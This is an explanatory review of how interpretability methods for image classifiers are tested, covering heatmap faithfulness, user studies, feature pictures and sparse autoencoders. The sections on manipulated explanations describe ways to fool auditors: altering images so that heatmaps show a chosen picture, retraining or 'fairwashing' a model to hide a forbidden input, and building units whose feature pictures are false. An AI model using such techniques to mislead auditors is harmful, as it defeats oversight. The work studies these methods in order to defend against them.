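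They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to other images made it predict the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue. They then compared maps using SSIM, the similarity measure from the randomisation tests. The table shows the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate a child's age.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
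|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed and sound networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the methods can mark a visible tag when the network relies on it. But the scores in the second row are not much lower, so the methods can also mark a tag that the network ignores. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient's score was higher for the sound network (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). All four methods did poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

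The third row represents someone who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't alert this person to the problem. Their scores are less clear-cut, because by their rule of thumb a score between 0.2 and 0.4 means weak similarity, so three of the methods gave the two networks rather different maps. But someone with only one network couldn't make that comparison, and no heatmap can mark a tag that isn't in the image.

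*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective even when the cue is unknown. It too compares explanations from flawed and sound networks, so it shows whether the explanations contain information about the flaw, not whether a person with only one network would notice it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model. Only some participants received a warning about possible accidental cues. The table gives the median ratings for the flawed network.

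| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on something the user names in advance, such as stripes. Only people who saw these scores and had received a warning clearly rejected the flawed network. The heatmaps lowered the median from 4 to 3, so they may have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the network.

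These results are compatible with the horse case. The tag was visible, always near the same corner, and present in a fifth of the horse photographs, so anyone who looked at enough heatmaps was likely to see it. The people who found it were also experts in the method. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test LRP or SpRAy, so their results don't show whether grouping the maps would have helped.

### Can people use heatmaps to judge a network's answers?

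Besides finding shortcuts, people can use heatmaps to decide whether to believe a particular answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this use with 320 members of the public. Each participant saw 40 images with the label chosen by the network ResNet-34 and its confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap, while others saw the three most similar training images with the same label. Ten of the 40 images were easy checks to screen out careless participants, and only the other 30 counted towards the results. About a third of those 30 were adversarial examples, made to fool the network.

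| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation looks for the small part of an image that makes the network most confident in its label. The fourth row is a control, because a separate program made those maps without using the classifier. On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of heatmap were not statistically significant. On dog breeds, people who saw extremal perturbation maps or similar images did significantly worse than those who saw no explanation.

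The heatmaps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the others by how often such cases occur in ImageNet. An automatic rule that accepted the network's answer whenever its confidence was high enough was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw heatmaps were right up to 88.8% of the time. But people who saw the control maps also beat the automatic rule by at least about six points, so much of the benefit can't have come from information about the classifier.

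On ordinary dog photographs, people with heatmaps did worse than the automatic rule. Most participants knew little about dog breeds, and a map that marks a dog's head doesn't show which breed has a head like that. In a small follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers, similar images also did better than Grad-CAM, by 76.7% to 68.0%.

### Can people learn to predict what a network will do?

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heatmaps teach people a rule that they can apply to new images. In each of three rounds, the 1,150 participants saw five images with the network's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images. The new images had no heatmaps, so participants could not simply read the answer from one.

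In the first of three tasks, a network told huskies from wolves largely by whether the background was snow or grass. In the second, a network distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which the participants couldn't tell apart by shape. In the third, a network often confused two species of fox from ImageNet. The table gives people's accuracy over the three rounds relative to that of a group that saw no heatmaps, so values above 1 mean that the heatmaps helped.

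| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Control map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. In the husky task, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the network's answers correctly in the last round, compared with 62.9% for people without heatmaps. SmoothGrad was the only method with a statistically significant benefit in both of the first two tasks, and no method helped in the fox task.

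The husky result shows that ordinary people can discover a shortcut from heatmaps, at least if it is as large and easy to name as a snowy background. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed with the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. A heatmap may mark a fox's ears without showing whether their width or their pointed shape matters. In support of this, they found that the more alike the marked regions of the two classes looked, the less useful the heatmaps were.

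Neither study tested LRP, and both used methods from before 2021. Their results also depend on the task, so they don't give a general ranking of methods.

### Do automatic scores predict what helps people?

Nguyen and colleagues measured how people's accuracy correlated with the pointing game and with two scores for how well a map overlaps a box around the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero. That isn't very surprising, because knowing whether a map covers the object doesn't help much in judging whether the label is right.

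Colin and colleagues found that the deletion test, which is meant to measure faithfulness, was a poor predictor of how useful a method was to people. The relationship may even have been negative, with some of the methods that did best on deletion among the least useful. This may be because a faithful map can be too complicated to learn from, or because deletion is a poor measure of faithfulness, given its problems with unnatural images. Their data can't separate these explanations. Either way, a developer can't assume that the method with the best deletion score will help users most.

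### Choosing the heatmap by altering the image

People can also manipulate heatmaps to deceive viewers. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that a barely noticeable change to an image can make the heatmap show nearly any chosen picture while the network's output stays almost the same. In one example, the heatmap became readable text saying that the explanation had been manipulated.

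If x is the original image, g the network's output, h the heatmap and hᵗ the heatmap the attacker wants, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that makes this sum small:

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target, the second keeps the output the same, and γ sets the balance between them. The attacker starts from the original image and adjusts its pixels in a few thousand small steps. A ReLU's slope changes only at a single point, so it gives the search no information about how to change the heatmap. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation during the search and tested the result on the original network.

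They attacked six heatmap methods on VGG-16, including LRP with the z+ rule and the bounded-pixel rule, using 100 images for each method. The altered images closely reproduced the target maps for all six, and every classification stayed the same. Similar attacks worked on three other networks.

### Why tiny changes can transform the map

The two-input network from the earlier sections, f = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how this can happen. The inputs (1.53, 1.49) and (1.49, 1.51) are nearly the same, and f is exactly 6 for both. But the second ReLU is active only for the first input, so the gradient changes from (1, 3) to (2, 2) and the LRP-0 map from (1.53, 4.47) to (2.98, 3.02).

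All inputs with an output of 6 form a line, like a contour on a map of hills, and the gradient is at right angles to it. In a ReLU network, the line consists of straight pieces that meet at corners. A small step along the line past a corner leaves the output unchanged but turns the gradient sharply. In a deep network with thousands of pixels, the contour is a surface with an enormous number of corners, so an attacker has many directions to choose from.

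The z+ map hardly changes in this example, from (3.04, 2.96) to (2.98, 3.02), but the attack on VGG-16 also worked against the z+ rule. Dombrowski and colleagues proved their explanation only for the gradient, so it is less clear why LRP is vulnerable.

Their proof uses the smooth approximation to the ReLU, called softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

The larger β is, the more closely the curve follows the ReLU's corner. As long as the gradient doesn't become too small, its direction can change by at most β · C · d between two images with the same score. Here C depends on the network's weights, and d is the distance between the images along the contour surface. That distance can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two images that look the same can still have very different maps.

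Based on the formula, one defence is to compute the heatmap on a copy of the network with softplus units and a small β, while using the original network for the answer. With β around 1, this largely restored the original maps for all six methods. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needs 10 to 50 passes instead of one.

Neither defence is complete. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map, although Dombrowski and colleagues found that this was considerably harder. The smoothed map also explains a slightly different network from the one that made the decision. With β = 1, a unit whose inputs sum to zero outputs 0.69 instead of 0, so some of the evidence in the map may come from units that were inactive in the original.

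### Choosing the heatmap by altering the network

A company that wants its model to look harmless can change the model instead of each image. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) retrains a network so that its heatmaps mislead. The retraining may also change what the network relies on, in which case the new maps would be correct, so the paper uses AOPC to check for this.

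*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains in theory why such manipulation is possible. Real data occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most combinations of pixel values, for example, look like noise and never occur as photographs. The paper treats real data as a surface in this space and proves that one can freely choose a function's slope at right angles to the surface without changing its values on the surface. The gradient includes that slope, so a developer can change the heatmap without changing any decision on real data.

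Suppose a lender's records contain two fields, x₁ and x₂, that always have the same value, and the lender is not allowed to use x₁. Consider the model

f = x₁ + c · (x₂ − x₁)

The second term is zero for every real applicant, so c has no effect on anyone's score. But c does change the gradient, which is (1 − c, c). The gradient puts all the weight on the forbidden field when c = 0 and all of it on the other field when c = 1. When c = 100, the gradient is (−99, 100).

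The map for c = 1 is faithful to the formula, which reduces to x₂ and no longer uses x₁. But it would be wrong to conclude that the lender has stopped treating applicants differently according to x₁, because every applicant gets the same score as before.

One defence is to keep only the part of the gradient that runs along the data surface. In the example, the two fields always change together across real applicants, so the remaining gradient is (0.5, 0.5) whatever c is. The developer can no longer choose the map, but someone has to estimate the direction of the surface at every input, which is difficult for photographs. The corrected map also can't show which of the two fields the model uses.

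Editing the input exposed the horse tag, but it can fail here too. If an auditor changes only x₁, the edited applicant is unlike any in the data, and with c = 1 the score stays the same. The auditor would do better to compare the scores of real applicants with different values of x₁, because the manipulation doesn't change those scores.

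## Can pictures of learned features be tested in the same way?

Heatmaps may have failed in the fox task because they show where the evidence lies but not what the network detected there. Researchers use pictures of learned features to fill this gap. Each picture shows what a unit inside the network responds to in general. A unit is usually one channel of a convolutional layer, which is the output of one filter.

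Removal tests don't transfer directly to pictures of learned features. A heatmap concerns one image, and covering parts of that image can show that the map is wrong. A feature picture is supposed to describe a unit's response to every image. If the picture shows a dog's eye, covering the eye in the picture will probably lower the unit's activation, but the picture is still misleading if the unit doesn't respond to eyes in real photographs, or responds just as strongly to buttons. To find out, someone has to use the picture to predict the unit's response to new images and then check the prediction.

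### Searching for the most exciting image

Activation maximisation treats the picture as the solution of an optimisation problem:

x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − λ · Ω(x)]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, averaged over all positions if the unit is a channel. The regulariser Ω(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural, and λ sets its weight. The search usually starts from random noise. It computes how each pixel affects the expression in brackets, changes all the pixels slightly to increase its value, and repeats this many times.

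*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports that the result looks noisy without a regulariser. Developers add penalties and also randomly shift and rotate the image during the search, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. This makes the pictures easier to read, but part of what the viewer sees may come from the regulariser.

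Suppose a unit sees only two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, and its activation is x₁, so it ignores x₂. A penalty of ½(x₁² + x₂²) stops the pixels from growing without limit. The picture that maximises the activation minus this penalty is (1, 0), which describes the unit correctly. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so one might add a second penalty of (x₁ − x₂)². The best picture is then (0.6, 0.4), and the second pixel looks like part of the feature although the unit doesn't respond to it.

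A simpler method is to run many photographs through the network and show the ones that excite the unit most. This needs no regulariser, but things that occur together in photographs are hard to separate. For example, a unit that responds to dogs' eyes and one that responds to whole dog faces may have the same top images. Supporters of synthetic pictures argue that optimisation isolates the part that causes the response. Both methods show only what excites the unit most, so they can miss a second feature that excites it to, say, 70% of its maximum.

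### Choosing examples by relevance

A unit can be highly active without mattering much to the decision. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, therefore combined example images with LRP. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) runs the usual backward pass, but in one layer it keeps only the relevance of a chosen unit c:

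Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · δⱼ꜀ · Rⱼ

The factor δⱼ꜀ is 1 if unit j is c, and 0 for every other unit in that layer. For the two-input network f = 2h₁ − h₂ from the earlier sections, LRP-0 gave the map (2, 3) for the input (2, 1). Keeping only the relevance that passes through h₁ gives (4, 2), and keeping only the relevance through h₂ gives (−2, 1). These two conditional maps sum to the ordinary map, but they also show that x₁ raises the score through h₁ and lowers it through h₂, which the ordinary map does not show.

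To show what a unit stands for, Achtibat and colleagues pick the images in which it is most relevant to a class, rather than those in which it is most active. They call this relevance maximisation and display only the parts of each image that the conditional map marks. In one VGG-16 network, several filters looked redundant because they responded to buttons on both laptops and remote controls, but they differed in relevance. Filters for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop", while a filter for keyboard layouts did roughly the opposite.

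The method also helped trace a watermark. An ordinary heatmap for a photograph of a safe marked a band across the middle, where there was a watermark. The images that most strongly activated the filters responsible suggested that these filters detect white strokes, while the images chosen by relevance suggested that they detect written characters. One of the filters was also relevant for whistles, mops and can openers, whose photographs contained similar watermarks. But the network used the same filter for a puma's whiskers and for spiders' webs, so deleting it could harm legitimate decisions.

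Achtibat and colleagues then switched off the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark, one after another. They concluded that the watermark had helped the network but wasn't decisive. This is a removal test on filters instead of pixels. It measures how much the network relied on the filters, but not whether "written characters" describes them correctly.

They also tested the method on people without specialist knowledge, recruiting 25 participants online for each of five explanation methods. One network had learned to use a thick black border around the image and another had not. Participants had to decide from the explanation whether the border had affected the prediction.

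| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw ordinary LRP or SHAP explanations were also less accurate than those who saw CRP. People who saw integrated gradients did hardly better than guessing, yet they were the most confident. CRP users rated their explanations the least clear. CRP's advantage is large, but its users saw both conditional maps and example images, so the study can't show which of the two helped. The participants also knew which cue to look for, unlike someone searching for an unknown shortcut.

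### Can people predict what a unit will respond to?

Borowski and colleagues tested feature pictures by having people use them to predict a unit's response. For a unit in the network Inception V1, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range, which made the task as easy as possible.

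The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the difference and found no clear advantage for experts. The test images were also photographs, which could give photographs an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to understand how networks respond to real images, which seems right.

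Synthetic pictures might still be better at isolating what causes a response. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 crowd workers. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit, each with a square of an average colour, such as grey-brown, in a different place. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

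| Images shown as help | Choosing between two photographs (Borowski and colleagues) | Choosing between two covered copies (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic pictures | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

In the second task, synthetic pictures were no better than photographs, and neither helped much. Choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have been right about 63% of the time. The squares were all the same size, so they may have been too crude to separate an eye from the face around it. But the experiment does not support the claim that synthetic pictures are better at showing causes.

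In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found that larger networks did not have clearer units, even though they have more units to devote to separate features. They compared nine networks by asking people to choose between two photographs, and collected more than 130,000 responses for 767 units. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. When people had photographs to help them, they scored around 80% for every network, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, another name for Inception V1. Photographs again helped more than synthetic pictures. Scores dropped sharply when the researchers made the task harder by using less extreme test images.

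Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of the networks, but replaced the most exciting reference images with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal very little about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32, presumably because the least exciting images let them rule out a wrong answer.

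ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the 2023 study, 83% to 80%, but relative to these new baselines ViT-B/32, the transformer, comes out ahead. The advantage of photographs over synthetic pictures is probably more reliable, since Borowski and colleagues also found it when they showed only exciting images. With a single image as help, the scores were 73% for a photograph and about 65% for a synthetic picture.

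### Networks built to mislead the pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a feature picture can have nothing to do with how a unit responds to photographs. As with manipulated heatmaps, the trick requires changing the network. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. A small added classifier, E, outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture at any stage of the search. With a large constant k, the deceptive unit A works like this:

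B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, which sets B to zero and makes unit A equal to F, so A responds to feathers. During activation maximisation, E is 0, which sets C to zero and makes A equal to D, so the picture of A shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues manipulated the whole last layer of Inception V1 in this way, and could even make the units' pictures show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

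Another version needs no classifier, because synthetic pictures excite units far more strongly than photographs do. The researchers added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds anything a photograph produces. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 then had nearly the same picture, and accuracy didn't change. An outside auditor who relied on such pictures would learn nothing about how these units respond to photographs.

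Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar mismatch in an ordinary network. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by synthetic pictures of a class with those produced by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In roughly the first two thirds of Inception V1's layers, the synthetic pictures scored close to 0.

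Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature pictures don't explain how the network processes natural images. That conclusion seems too strong. They tested only one way of making pictures and only the last layer's units, and two images can share the feature that excites a unit but differ in many other ways. People also couldn't have reached 82% with pictures unrelated to the units' responses to photographs. Still, the mismatch is a good reason to treat a synthetic picture as a hypothesis, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such pictures to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it.

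### What a maximum can't tell you

We can infer little about a function's other values from its maximum, and no better search or regulariser would change that. Geirhos and colleagues make this precise by supposing that someone knows exactly which inputs give a unit's lowest and highest activations, and what those two activations are. If that person guesses the midpoint of the two activations for every other input, the guess is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the pictures can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee a correct answer to whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

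Two very simple units with inputs between 0 and 1 show why:

| Unit | Lowest value | Highest value | Value at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ | 0 at (0, 0) | 1 at (1, 1) | 0.9 |
| 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ | 0 at (0, 0) | 1 at (1, 1) | 0.1 |

Both units have the same pictures, but they respond very differently to an input that contains only the first feature. If even linear units can be this ambiguous, assuming that a unit is simple doesn't help much. The guarantee holds again for linear functions of a single input, and a weaker one is possible if the activation can change only slowly as the input changes.

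Like the impossibility theorem for attributions, this result concerns the worst case. It doesn't contradict the experiments in which people predicted responses well, because those mostly used test images from the extremes of a unit's responses, where the pictures are most informative. Scores dropped on less extreme images, as one would expect if a unit's extremes don't determine much of its other behaviour. Showing real photographs doesn't solve this problem if they all come from the top of the unit's range.

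### Features from sparse autoencoders

One channel often responds to several unrelated things, and then no single picture can describe it. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have units, by giving each feature its own combination of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these features. It turns a layer's activation vector e into a longer vector z, in which few entries should be active at once, and then rebuilds e:

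z = σ(W(e − b₀) + b₁), ê = Vz + b₀

Training sets the matrices W and V and the biases so that ê is close to e and z is sparse. The function σ helps keep z sparse by setting many of its entries to zero. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and researchers describe it with pictures, just as they would a unit.

Colin and colleagues tested such features in six vision transformers with 377 participants. Their autoencoders allowed only 38 features to be active for each image patch, out of 7,680 in most of the models. Participants saw a synthetic picture of a feature and nine photographs that activated it, with heatmaps showing where the feature was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph, so they had no wrong options to eliminate. Others described the feature in words, and a separate model measured how well the description matched the photographs that activated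 the feature.

| Model | Click score | Match of description | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 |

Descriptions paired with the wrong feature's photographs had a match score of about 0.19. The last four are general-purpose models the same size as ViT-B, and all had less understandable features. People felt most confident about DINOv2, although they were worst at locating its features.

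Models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas did best, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between this property and the click score. However, the correlation covers only six models, and both measures depend on the same heatmaps. The researchers scored each click by the heatmap's value at that point, using RISE, the method based on random masks. When they rescored the clicks with another attribution method, the broad order of the models stayed the same, but a test of feature pictures can still depend on the heatmap method used for scoring.

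A cheaper approach lets a language model do the predicting. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a test from language models, in which the words that excite a feature are already text. For photographs they first had to generate captions:

1. Divide each photograph into 16 patches and generate a caption for every patch.
2. Give a language model the captions and activations from five photographs that excite the feature, and ask what the feature represents.
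3. Give it that description with captions from ten other photographs, five exciting and five random, and ask it to predict the activations.
4. Correlate the predictions with the real activations.

This test covered 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations well, but the average correlation was low, ranging from 0.02 to 0.43. Other common measures of feature interpretability mostly did not agree with this score or with one another. So an autoencoder can be accurate and sparse without having features that people can describe.

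A low score is hard to interpret, because the captions may have left out what excites the feature. The captions do carry some information, since shuffling them in one setting reduced the correlation from 0.35 to about zero. In a survey of 16 people, the language model and the participants tended to do well on the same images. That correlation was 0.62, but it came from only two features and 14 images, with a confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87. A high score is also limited as evidence, because the test photographs are either among the most exciting or random, so a description can do well without being right about the cases in between.

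*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) instead compares features with concepts that people have labelled in images. This avoids the captioning step, but it can only confirm features that match a concept somebody thought to label. None of these tests shows whether the network uses a feature in its decisions. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis and tests it by intervening in the model. For example, one can suppress the supposed "feather" feature and see whether the model's answers about birds change as expected.
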